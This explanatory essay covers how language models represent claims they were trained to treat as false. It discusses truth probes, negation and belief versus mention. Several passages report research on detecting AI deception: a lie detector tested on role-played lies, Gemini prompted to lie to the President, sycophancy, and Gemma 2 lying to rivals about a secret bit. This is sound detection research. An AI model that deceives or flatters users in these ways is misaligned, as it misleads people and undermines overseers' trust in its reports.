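# How language models represent claims they have been taught are false

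## What it means for a model to know that a claim is false

Most cake recipes call for an oven at about 350°F. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained language models on documents that falsely presented 450°F as standard, then examined whether the models had come to believe it. A person who read those documents could remember what they say and where they came from without believing them, and go on baking at 350°F. It is not obvious that a language model can do the same, or what would count as evidence that it had.

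A claim is any statement that can be true or false, whoever makes it. A model believes a claim if, without being told to pretend, it treats the claim as true when it answers, reasons and acts. A claim is known-false for a model if the model can state it and identify it as false, and does not rely on it.

A model can have one of four relations to the 450°F claim. First, the claim may be unfamiliar. The model has not encountered it or learned anything that settles it, so it guesses or declines to answer. Probably no current model is in this position about cakes, but it is common for events after a model's training data ends. When Slocum and colleagues asked an unmodified model about such events, it declined to answer about half the time. Second, the model may believe the claim. Third, it may deny the claim only by inference, because it has learned 350°F and the two figures conflict. It would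 reject 425°F or 500°F in the same way, and it has stored nothing about 450°F in particular. Fourth, the claim may be known-false, which means the model has stored both the claim and the fact that it is wrong.

Denial by inference and known-false are easy to confuse, since both produce a "no" to the question "Do cakes bake at 450°F?" But only a model that holds the claim as known-false can answer "What wrong baking temperature do those documents give?" without a hint. The two should also differ when the model doesn't know the true temperature well, because a model that denies by inference then loses its only reason to reject the claim.

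A model has to represent what a claim says in order to identify it as false, so finding the 450°F cake claim inside a model is no evidence that the model believes it. Philosophers standardly treat belief as one of several attitudes that a mind can take toward the same proposition, alongside doubt, hope and fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes the common image of a "belief box", in which a representation counts as a belief only if it is ready for use in inference and planning. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, apply the idea to language models by asking whether a model can internally tag a sentence as true or false and then use the tag in working out what to write. To find out whether a model believes the cake claim, we therefore need to know what status it stores with the content.

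### Where a model could keep a claim

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network transforms each token's list. The layer adds its result to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's total to compute a probability for every possible next token. For example, after "The normal temperature for baking a cake is", a good model gives "350" a high probability and "aardvark" a very low one.

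A model's weights are the numbers that determine how each layer computes, and they stay the same from one text to the next. Its activations, which include the residual stream, are the values it computes while processing a particular text, and they last only as long as the processing does. What a model has learned about cakes is stored in its weights and affects its activations when it processes a question about cakes. Researchers therefore look in the activations for a tag that marks a claim as true or false, usually with a simple classifier called a probe.

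Training sets the weights. In pre-training, the model reads an enormous body of text and predicts each token $x_t$ from the ones before it. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss

$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gave the actual next token a high probability. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower body of material. It can use the same next-token loss, or it can use people's ratings of the model's answers, as in the reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

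That formula has no term for truth. Training on a document that asserts 450°F raises the probability of "450" where it occurs, and so does training on a document that quotes the figure to reject it. Only the surrounding words differ. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) are sceptical of training as a way to change a model's beliefs. Pre-training uses a fixed body of text and RLHF a fixed set of ratings, so neither requires a model to learn to revise its beliefs in response to new information, and a few more steps of next-token prediction may not engage any such ability. However, they also report that during fine-tuning models sometimes rely more on sources that have proved informative, so a model might weigh what it is trained on, at least a little.

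Reading a document in a prompt affects a model very differently from training on it. If a user pastes an article about 450°F cakes into the prompt, the weights don't change, so the next conversation starts from the same state as before. Until the current conversation ends, the model can attend to the whole article, including any line at the top saying that the article is wrong. If a developer trains the model on the article instead, the model no longer has the text when someone asks a question, only its effect on the weights. The warning can then help only if training also changed the weights in a way that links the warning to the right claim.

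### Five checks

Known-false, as defined above, breaks down into five things that a researcher can test:

1. The model can state the claim (that cakes normally bake at 450°F).
2. It can say who asserts it, or in what documents it appears.
3. It denies the claim when asked, in more than one wording.
4. It does not use the claim in related tasks.
5. It represents the claim internally as false.

Slocum and colleagues give good examples of the fourth check. They asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget (ovens that run hotter wear out sooner). None of these requests mentions the claim, so a model cannot pass just by recognising a sentence it has learned to reject.

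The four conditions should give different patterns:

| Check | Unfamiliar | Believed | Denied by inference | Known-false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the claim | No | Yes | Only if the question supplies it | Yes |
| Says who asserts it | No | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Denies it when asked | Unpredictable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps it out of related tasks | Has nothing to use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Represents it as false | No clear status | No | Probably | Yes |

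Denial, on its own, cannot separate the last two columns. Nor can being able to recite the claim separate belief from known-false.

Real models do not always fit into one column. Slocum and colleagues taught one model that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square). The model used the cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. The equivalent for cakes would be a model that tells a user 450°F is wrong and then writes 450 into the oven's code. Such a model passes the denial check, at least in one format, but fails the check on use.

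An odder case comes from a version of Qwen3-32B that had gone through the 450°F cake training. This model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in one transcript it mentioned both temperatures, acknowledged that 350°F is common advice, and settled on 450°F. It rejected the true figure even though it could state it and say roughly who holds it. This is nearly the known-false pattern with the two claims swapped. It shows that a model can represent "people say this, but it is wrong" about baking temperatures, although here the model applied that label to the true figure.

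A model can also fail the denial check while its internal representation of the claim barely changes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character questions and answers for each of 15 historical personas. They then tested it on statements that are false today but that the persona would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. The models took on their characters almost perfectly, but a probe showed that their internal representations of the false statements moved only 5% of the way from the average false statement toward the average true one. The models stood by the claim 14% of the time when challenged with "Are you sure?" and reasoned from it in a follow-up question 35% of the time. Heavier character training raised those rates to 62% and 70%, but the internal shift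 was still only 12%.

So behaviour can change a lot while the internal measure changes a little. The two are related, since within a persona the model was more likely to defend statements that the probe placed nearer to true. But the average correlation was only 0.21, which is too weak to use one measure in place of the other. Role-play also makes a failure of the denial check hard to interpret. A model playing a baker from a world where cakes are baked at 450°F will insist on 450°F, which doesn't show what it would do out of character.

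### Whether "belief" is the right word

All of this assumes that a language model can believe things, which is disputed. One side defines belief by behaviour. *Belief* describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is in his head. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a general account on this intuition. In his account, to have a belief is to behave in a pattern that an observer can predict by treating the believer as a rational agent with that belief and suitable desires.

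*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adopts Dennett's account for language models on practical grounds. Programmers already say that a chatbot "thinks" they are using the wrong software package, and saying so helps them fix the prompt. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes a narrower version from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which a model believes P if "it consistently outputs P" or something to the same effect when asked directly about P. This is easy to measure, but it covers only the denial check. Whether the gravity model counted as a believer would depend on how the question was asked.

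The best evidence that the wider behavioural notion does some work comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They put 16 differently worded requests to each model about each of 500 cases in three fields: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and which way a social science experiment came out. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision $j$ the assumed link was

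$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z),$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The constant $\beta_j$ sets how sharply the decision depends on the belief, and the ratio $-\alpha_j/\beta_j$ sets how strong the belief must be before the model is more likely than not to act.

If a model's answers had no common source, a $z$ estimated from some of them would not help predict the rest. For the most capable models, the estimate ranked held-out answers correctly in about 80 to 95% of pairs of cases, where chance would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions, so one degree of belief per case seems about right. However, the cases were open questions, not settled falsehoods like the cake claim. A sceptic can also accept these results and still say that "belief"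 is only a handy summary of the outputs. Smolin and Wilder explicitly set aside whether the behavioural theory of belief is correct.

One sceptical argument is that a language model only predicts sequences of words, and so does not really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the trained system manages to earn the reward. Evolution rewarded reproduction, and humans nonetheless track the truth about many things, because doing so helped. Tracking which sentences are true might help a model predict text in the same way. They call this a live hypothesis and no more, and they want it tested inside the model. Their reason is partly practical. An experimenter can offer a person a dollar for a correct forecast, whereas a model cannot collect the dollar and may not want it; on the other hand, every number inside the model is open to inspection.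 (Smith and colleagues are more relaxed about this, and allow that a model could have a belief without any easily located representation of it.)

Another doubt is whether a model's representations count as beliefs at all. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that not every representation of the world is a belief, because beliefs are supposed to be true and a false one is defective. If a database stores "cakes bake at 450°F", the mistake was made by whoever entered it, not by the database. Hase and colleagues take seriously the possibility that language models are more like databases than agents. They note that RLHF does push models toward truthful and consistent answers to some extent, which gives some reason to hold a model's answers to the standard of truth, but nobody knows how strong this effect is.

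Role-play raises the hardest practical problem. Models learn from text by millions of authors, and some researchers think of them as simulators that produce whichever author or character fits the context. Hase and colleagues observe that, on this view, it is unclear whose belief changes when someone edits a model to say 450°F. Smith and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt in which it guards a secret facility and has a reason to lie to the President. Gemini answered with stage directions in which it snapped to attention, its posture "ramrod straight", which looks much more like writing fiction than deceiving anyone. When told that it could stop role-playing, it nearly always went back to describing itself as Gemini. But when a prompt simply told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to persuade it otherwise. "Pretend you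 are Qwen" did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that some prompts lead a model to role-play and others change what it believes, probably depending on how plausible the prompt is.

It is also unclear whether the belief belongs to the trained model, a character, or one run of the model on one conversation. Smolin and Wilder let models reason for a while, split each run into several copies and questioned the copies separately. Beliefs shifted meaningfully over the course of the reasoning, so it sometimes makes sense to attribute a belief to a single run rather than to the model as a whole.

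Researchers can run experiments despite these difficulties, but they need a rule for when to say that a model believes something. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts any of three grounds. The conversation may contain clear evidence for the claim, the model may assert the claim once the experimenter removes whatever was pressing it to say otherwise, or the model may have done well in training on text that it could predict only by internalising the claim. The second ground suits the cake example well, because the experimenter can drop the persona and the incentive and ask again. The third is less reliable. Smith and colleagues warn that researchers cannot assume a model holds a belief just because they trained it to, and have to test for the belief as they would in any other model. The difficulty is worse when the training documents state the 450°F claim and also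 call it false, since a model could learn to predict both the claim and the warning and still set the oven to 450°F.

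## Reading truth and falsity from activations

The fifth check is whether a model represents a claim internally as false. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, assuming that at some layer a flat boundary separates the activations for true statements from those for false ones, whatever the statements are about. They call the direction across this boundary, from false to true, a truth direction.

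### Building a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe a simple method in *The Geometry of Truth*. They started with true and false sentences that share a template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". They chose facts that their models, from Meta's LLaMA-2 family, very likely knew.

It is important to match the true and false sentences, because if the true ones mentioned France more often, a probe could score well just by detecting "France". In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) argues that a probe's score means little unless we know how well simple features of the input already predict the answer. Garg applied this test to four influential probing studies, one of them about truth. Some of the studies' claims held up, but for others the text itself largely explained the results.

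Marks and Tegmark then ran the model on each sentence and recorded the residual stream at the full stop. They had found this position in an earlier experiment, where they gave the model a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced its activations, one token and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacing the activations at the end of the sentence pushed the model towards "TRUE", which suggests that the model had summarised the statement there.

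The full stop is also the same token in every sentence. Vicidomini (2026) left it out in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* and found that true and false statements were slightly separable at the input of six small models, before the models had computed anything. The measurement was picking up differences between the final words themselves.

The last step is to average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false statements, and subtract:

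$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing. To classify a new statement, the probe subtracts the average activation of the statement's dataset from the statement's own activation to get $x$. It then computes $\sigma(\theta^\top x)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A result above 0.5 counts as "true".

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model produced these (invented) activations:

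| Statement | Truth | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 3) |
| Tokyo is in Japan | True | (1, 1) |
| Paris is in Japan | False | (−1, −1) |
| Tokyo is in France | False | (−1, −3) |

The two means are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so $\theta = (2, 4)$. The overall mean is (0, 0), so there is nothing to subtract. Suppose we apply the probe to sentences about Spanish, none of which were used to compute $\theta$. If "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'" has the activation (0.5, 1), its score is 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 = 5, and $\sigma(5)$ is about 0.99. If "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" has the activation (−0.5, −0.2), its score is −1.8, and $\sigma(-1.8)$ is about 0.14. The probe classifies both sentences correctly.

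Many researchers instead fit the direction by logistic regression, which finds the boundary that best separates the training examples. This can give a misleading direction if the activations also encode another feature, such as whether a place is in Europe, along a direction that overlaps with truth. Logistic regression then tilts its boundary to cancel the overlap. The tilted boundary classifies statements well, but the direction perpendicular to it is no longer the one along which truth varies. Marks and Tegmark estimate the direction with $\theta$ and add the tilt separately when they classify statements from the training dataset, scoring them with $\sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class means.

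### Transfer and a causal test

Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, these probes classified Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. They transferred less well in the 7-billion-parameter model.

The model must encode something relevant to truth beyond plausibility, which answers the possible objection that such a probe detects plausible text. True sentences are usually more probable than false ones, and for the Spanish translations the correlation between truth and the model's log probability was 0.95. But for negated translations it was −0.89. For example, the model finds France the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely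 word, and those probes did worse than chance on datasets where probable statements tend to be false.

None of this shows that the model uses the truth direction. To test that, they gave the model two labelled examples followed by a new Spanish translation and the words "This statement is:". They added $\theta$ to the activations at the end of the new statement and recorded $PD$, the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). The effect on false statements was

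$$\frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-},$$

where the superscripts + and − stand for true and false statements and the star marks the intervention. A value of 0 means no effect. A value of 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the mass-mean direction from affirmative and negated city sentences to false statements, to make the model call them true, scored 0.85. Subtracting it from true statements to get the opposite effect scored 0.97. The direction from logistic regression on the same sentences scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the translations about equally well. A probe can evidently classify statements accurately using a direction that has little influence on the model's answers.

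One awkward result of this experiment is that the mass-mean direction from the likely and unlikely text, which is a poor truth probe, still scored 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark don't fully explain this, but they point out that truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated in the Spanish translations. The causal test is less clean than it looks, because shifting plausibility and shifting truth should have much the same effect on this topic. Testing negated sentences would have been more informative.

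### Why negation breaks a probe

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences usually fails on sentences with "not" in them. To see why, suppose that in the two-number example, the first number tracks whether the statement is true and the second tracks whether the two things it names belong together. The two numbers always agree in affirmative sentences, so the probe learns to use both and gives more weight to the second.

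"Paris is not in France" is false, but Paris and France belong together, so its activation might be (−1, 2). Its score is 2 × (−1) + 4 × 2 = 6, which is confidently "true". "Paris is not in Japan" might be (1, −2), which scores −6, or confidently "false", so the probe gets both sentences wrong. We can fix this by adding negated versions of all four sentences to the training set. If "Tokyo is not in Japan" is also at (−1, 2) and "Tokyo is not in France" is also at (1, −2), the true mean moves to (1, 0) and the false mean to (−1, 0), so $\theta$ becomes (2, 0). The second number no longer affects the score, and every true sentence scores 2 and every false one −2.

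Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found this pattern in real models. They took affirmative sentences on six topics, made a negated copy of each, and fitted the activation of statement $j$ on topic $i$ as

$$\hat{a}_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\, t_G + \tau_{ij}\, p_i\, t_P.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is the polarity, +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in every sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative sentences and the opposite way in negated ones. In the example, $t_G$ is (1, 0) and $t_P$ is (0, 2). A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns a mixture of the two directions and cannot separate them.

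On topics left out of training, $t_G$ classified both affirmative and negated sentences well, while $t_P$ was accurate on affirmative sentences and close to 0% accurate on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues then built a lie detector from $t_G$ and tested it on role-playing scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent knows about termites in a house and needs to sell it. The detector separated clear lies from clear truths with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Both methods were about 94% accurate on ordinary sentences about new topics, but the new detector was only 75% accurate on sentences joined by "and" or "or".

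How much of the truth-related variation each of these two directions explains depends on the layer. Bürger and colleagues used layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examined every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variation and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and in later layers $t_P$ explained less while $t_G$ became dominant. Probes trained on affirmative sentences misclassified nearly all negated ones in layers 4 to 10, then classified them well in the middle layers. A plausible reading is that, for a sentence like "Paris is not the capital of France", the early layers represent the association between Paris and France, and later layers incorporate the "not", with layer 12 partway through that process.

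### When one direction is not enough

Vicidomini asked in July 2026 how much of a model's truth signal lies along a single axis. The method takes pairs of sentences that differ in one word ("The Sun is a star", "The Sun is a planet"), subtracts one activation from the other, and finds the direction along which these differences are largest overall. Vicidomini compared this axis with a logistic probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. The scores are AUCs, the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means every false statement scores above every true one.

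| Statements | Dominant axis | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts (45 pairs) | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact, often obscure facts (250 pairs) | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA (250 pairs) | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts. Vicidomini concludes that a single direction captures most of the truth signal when the model has learned the facts, less when it hasn't, and much less when the statements are of mixed kinds.

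The effect of mixing is large, but the effect of knowledge is doubtful. The gap between the two methods grows only from 0.051 to 0.062 between the first two rows. Vicidomini reports that the gap shrinks as knowledge rises within each family of models, but the paper's own figures don't support this. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 knew slightly less than the base version (34% against 36%) and had a far smaller gap (0.007 against 0.098). Of the two Granite models, the one that knew more also had the larger gap.

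The gap shows that the direction in which pairs differ most is not the one that best separates true from false. It does not imply that truth needs several directions, because a logistic probe also scores every statement along a single direction. On the mixed statements, one well-chosen direction still reached 0.841.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that models have both general and narrow truth directions. Probes trained on one domain transferred to most others but failed on some kinds of lying, including sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the domains together did well. The narrow directions steered the model's behaviour more effectively than the general ones.

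Probes have more trouble with claims that take some working out. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored an AUC of 0.57 on these lists of five, barely above chance, while a probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82. So the activations did contain the answer, but along a direction that the probe trained on shorter lists had not found. Probes also transferred badly from one-step to multi-step arithmetic. A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" therefore can't be relied on to judge whether a bakery's maintenance budget makes sense for ovens at 450°F. Probes can also fail when the format of the text changes. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens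 (2025) found poor transfer to longer conversations where the lie comes early.

### Where a truth direction could come from

Next-token training doesn't directly reward truth, so it is not obvious why a truth direction should exist. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that it arises because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

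The paper's direct evidence for this clustering is weak. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked about 2.1% of event mentions as certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both marked this way about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels mark events that the article says did not happen, rather than errors in the article.

The toy model is more persuasive, as a demonstration that clustering would be enough. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. An example would be "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that can tell from the first pair which kind of sequence it is reading can lower its loss on the last token. With very many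 possible attributes, the saving is

$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. This is a full bit at $\rho = 0.5$, but only about 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$, the value in their main experiment.

Even that small incentive was enough for the model to learn to distinguish true sequences from false ones, in two phases. The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, and then predicted the correct final attribute even after a false first pair. True and false sequences became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct final attribute after a false first pair, which lowers the loss.

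The mechanism relies on cancellation. After reading a subject $x$ and an attribute $y$, the model's running total contains, among other terms,

$$-\alpha_1 e_x + \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)},$$

where $e_x$ represents the subject, $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject to which the attribute really belongs, and the $\alpha$s are positive. For "France, Paris" both terms represent France and largely cancel. For "France, Rome" the model is left with minus France plus Italy, so the total is a longer vector. The next operation, normalisation, rescales every vector to the same length. That enlarges what remains of the true sequence, including the model's prediction for the next attribute, and so makes the prediction more confident. In the trained model the two kinds of sequence were linearly separable only after this step.

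Real language models are far more complicated, and Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible route to a truth direction. They found matching behaviour in Llama 3 8B. The correct answer in a factual sentence was about 4.5 times less probable when the sentence followed two false ones than when it followed true ones. Pushing the activations along the truth direction tended to make the correct answer more probable again.

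In the toy model, "true" means only that an attribute is frequent in training, and "false" means that it does not match what the model has memorised. The model flags "France, Rome" only because it has memorised Paris as the attribute for France. This is denial by inference, so a truth direction that arose this way would not by itself give a model any known-false claims.

### Whether "false" is a state of its own

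A two-way probe classifies every statement as either true or false. A low score for the 450°F claim could therefore mean that the model represents it as false, or that the model has nothing stored about baking temperatures. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these cases. They used true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and added statements about things they had made up, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," which no model can have learned to be true or false.

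Their probe combines three classifiers, one each for true statements, false statements, and statements that are neither. Each classifier separates its own kind of statement from the rest. If $z_k$ is the rescaled score from classifier $k$, the probability of that label is $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The classifiers use every token of the sentence, and training picks out the tokens that carry the signal. The signal is expected where the claim becomes complete, such as at "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". A final calibration step lets the probe return more than one label when the evidence is unclear.

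Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the three-way probe on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Two-way probes often confidently classified the made-up statements as true or false, even when they could abstain. The three-way probe did much better and transferred better to new topics. Steering a model along its "true" direction had more than twice the effect of steering along the mass-mean direction, though the method of Bürger and colleagues came close.

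These models seem to have a third signal that matches the "unfamiliar" condition, but it is less certain what that signal responds to. The made-up name "Staakess" looks odd whatever the sentence says about it, so the probe may detect strange names rather than the absence of a true-or-false judgment. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their made-up statements need further validation as a stand-in for real ignorance. Facts about real but obscure towns, or about events after a model's training data ends, would be a better test.

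Their other main finding is that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. If the two were opposite ends of one axis, the "true" and "false" directions would be exactly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −1. Both probes gave a similarity above −1, and the better probe gave the higher one.

This could happen even if truth and falsity were perfect opposites. Suppose true statements sit at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and made-up ones at (0, 2), where the second coordinate is higher for statements with strange names. The difference of means gives (1, 0) − (−0.5, 1) = (1.5, −1) as the direction from everything else to "true", and (−1.5, −1) as the direction from everything else to "false". Their cosine similarity is about −0.38 rather than −1, because both directions also point away from the made-up statements. The reported angles therefore don't show whether falsity is anything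 more than low truth.

The choice of false statements also limits the answer. The city dataset includes the false statement that Dharān is in Ecuador, which nobody claims. A model can reject it only because it has learned where Dharān is, or at least something that rules Ecuador out. To look for a separate known-false state, researchers would need to compare such invented errors with errors that people really make and that the model recognises as false. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge a related gap, which is that they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" because their statements were all uncontroversial.

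### What a working probe does not show

Researchers train a probe on statements they have labeled true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that these labels reflect facts about the world, not what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but there is no reason to expect a model that has never encountered Bissau to represent the statement as false. Training on such examples teaches the probe to reproduce the researchers' labels from whatever cues are available.

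A probe's output can also differ from the model's own answer. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) compared the two in two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On CREAK, a set of true and false assertions, GPT-J's own answers were 50.4% accurate, which is about chance, while a probe on its activations reached 71.0%. This gap does not necessarily mean that GPT-J gave answers it represented internally as false.

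Liu and colleagues checked how confident the probe and the model each were when they disagreed. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common only on CREAK, where the probe made many errors of its own. Most disagreements were of other kinds. Often the model gave a confident wrong answer while the probe was unsure. In other cases the probe and the model were good at different questions, and averaging their predictions on a set of science questions raised accuracy to 90.5%, from 88.6% for the probe alone. The comparison also favours the probe, which gets training examples that the model does not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the same kind of questions, its answers were more accurate than the probe's on two of the three datasets.

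*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a cleaner example in newer models, using negated statements about places. It measures $d'$, the distance between the scores of true and false statements in units of their spread. Zero is chance, a negative value means false statements tend to score higher than true ones, and 4.54 was the highest possible value here.

| Model | Probe, before post-training | Answers, before | Answers, after |
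|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Before post-training (the fine-tuning that produces an assistant), a probe could classify every statement correctly from Apertus's activations, but the model's own answers tended to be backwards. A probe trained on affirmative statements made the same mistake in Apertus and OLMo 2, so these models may have based their answers on whether the city and country belong together. Laubrock did not check this explanation against individual statements.

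Fine-tuning on example dialogues corrected the answers. To find where the correction occurred, Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned Apertus into the original at layer 16, only at the tokens after the statement. That alone raised $d'$ from −0.87 to 4.15, the highest value possible in that smaller sample. The original model had the information it needed but did not use it properly when answering. Similarly, a probe could correctly show that a model represents the 450°F claim as false while the model still tells users to set their ovens to 450°F.

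## Telling belief from mention

A truth probe scores whole sentences, and many sentences mention the claim that cakes bake at 450°F without asserting it, such as "The leaflet gives 450°F" and "Cakes don't bake at 450°F." Anyone who treats a probe's score as evidence of what a model believes first needs to know whether the score depends on the claim, the sentence that contains it, or the earlier text.

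### Six frames for one claim

A simple test is to put the same claim into six sentences, or frames, and compare a probe's scores. Suppose a model treats 350°F as the normal temperature and rejects 450°F. The table shows how the probe should score each frame, depending on what the probe tracks.

| Frame | Example | Model's own belief about the claim | Truth of the whole sentence | What the context asserts about the claim |
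|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted | Cakes normally bake at 450°F. | False | False | True |
| Negated | Cakes do not normally bake at 450°F. | False | True | False |
| Quoted | The leaflet contains the words "Cakes normally bake at 450°F." | False | True | Nothing |
| Attributed | Maria believes that cakes normally bake at 450°F. | False | True | Nothing |
| Fictional | In the novel, cakes normally bake at 450°F. | False | True | True in the novel |
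| Hypothetical | If cakes normally baked at 450°F, bakers would set their ovens to 450°F. | False | True | Supposed true |

The quoted, attributed and fictional sentences are true only if the leaflet, Maria and the novel are as the sentences describe them. A short passage placed before all six sentences can establish that they are.

Each sentence also needs a twin with 350°F in place of 450°F (and a second leaflet, cook and novel to match). A frame can raise or lower a probe's scores for reasons unrelated to truth, such as length or formatting, and comparing twins cancels much of that. Write $s_f(x)$ for the score of temperature $x$ in frame $f$, and let

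$$D_f = s_f(350) - s_f(450).$$

If the probe tracks the model's belief, $D$ is positive in all six frames. If it tracks the truth of the whole sentence, $D$ is positive for the asserted pair, negative for the negated pair and near zero for the other four pairs, where both twins are true. If it tracks what the context asserts, $D$ is near zero in every frame, but both temperatures score high when asserted and low when negated.

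A real probe's output may depend on both belief and sentence truth. Suppose $D$ is 4 for the asserted pair and −1 for the negated pair. If belief adds $b$ to $D$ in every frame, and sentence truth adds $w$ for the asserted pair and subtracts $w$ for the negated pair, then $b + w = 4$ and $b - w = -1$, so $b = 1.5$ and $w = 2.5$. As a check, $D$ should be about 1.5 in each of the other four frames.

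Plain assertions cannot separate these possibilities. When a model knows the facts, its belief about "Paris is in France" and the truth of that sentence always agree, so a probe that follows either one fits the training labels equally well. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how badly this can mislead. In his game, a model should report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit is also the answer the model should give, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned either. On conversations with rivals, such a probe ranked the cases almost perfectly backwards, with an AUC of 0.006, in a Gemma 2 9B model that always lied to rivals. It would be easy to conclude that the model had lost track of the truth. But a probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the bit perfectly. (The prompt stated the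 bit outright, so this shows that the information survived, not that the model believed it.)

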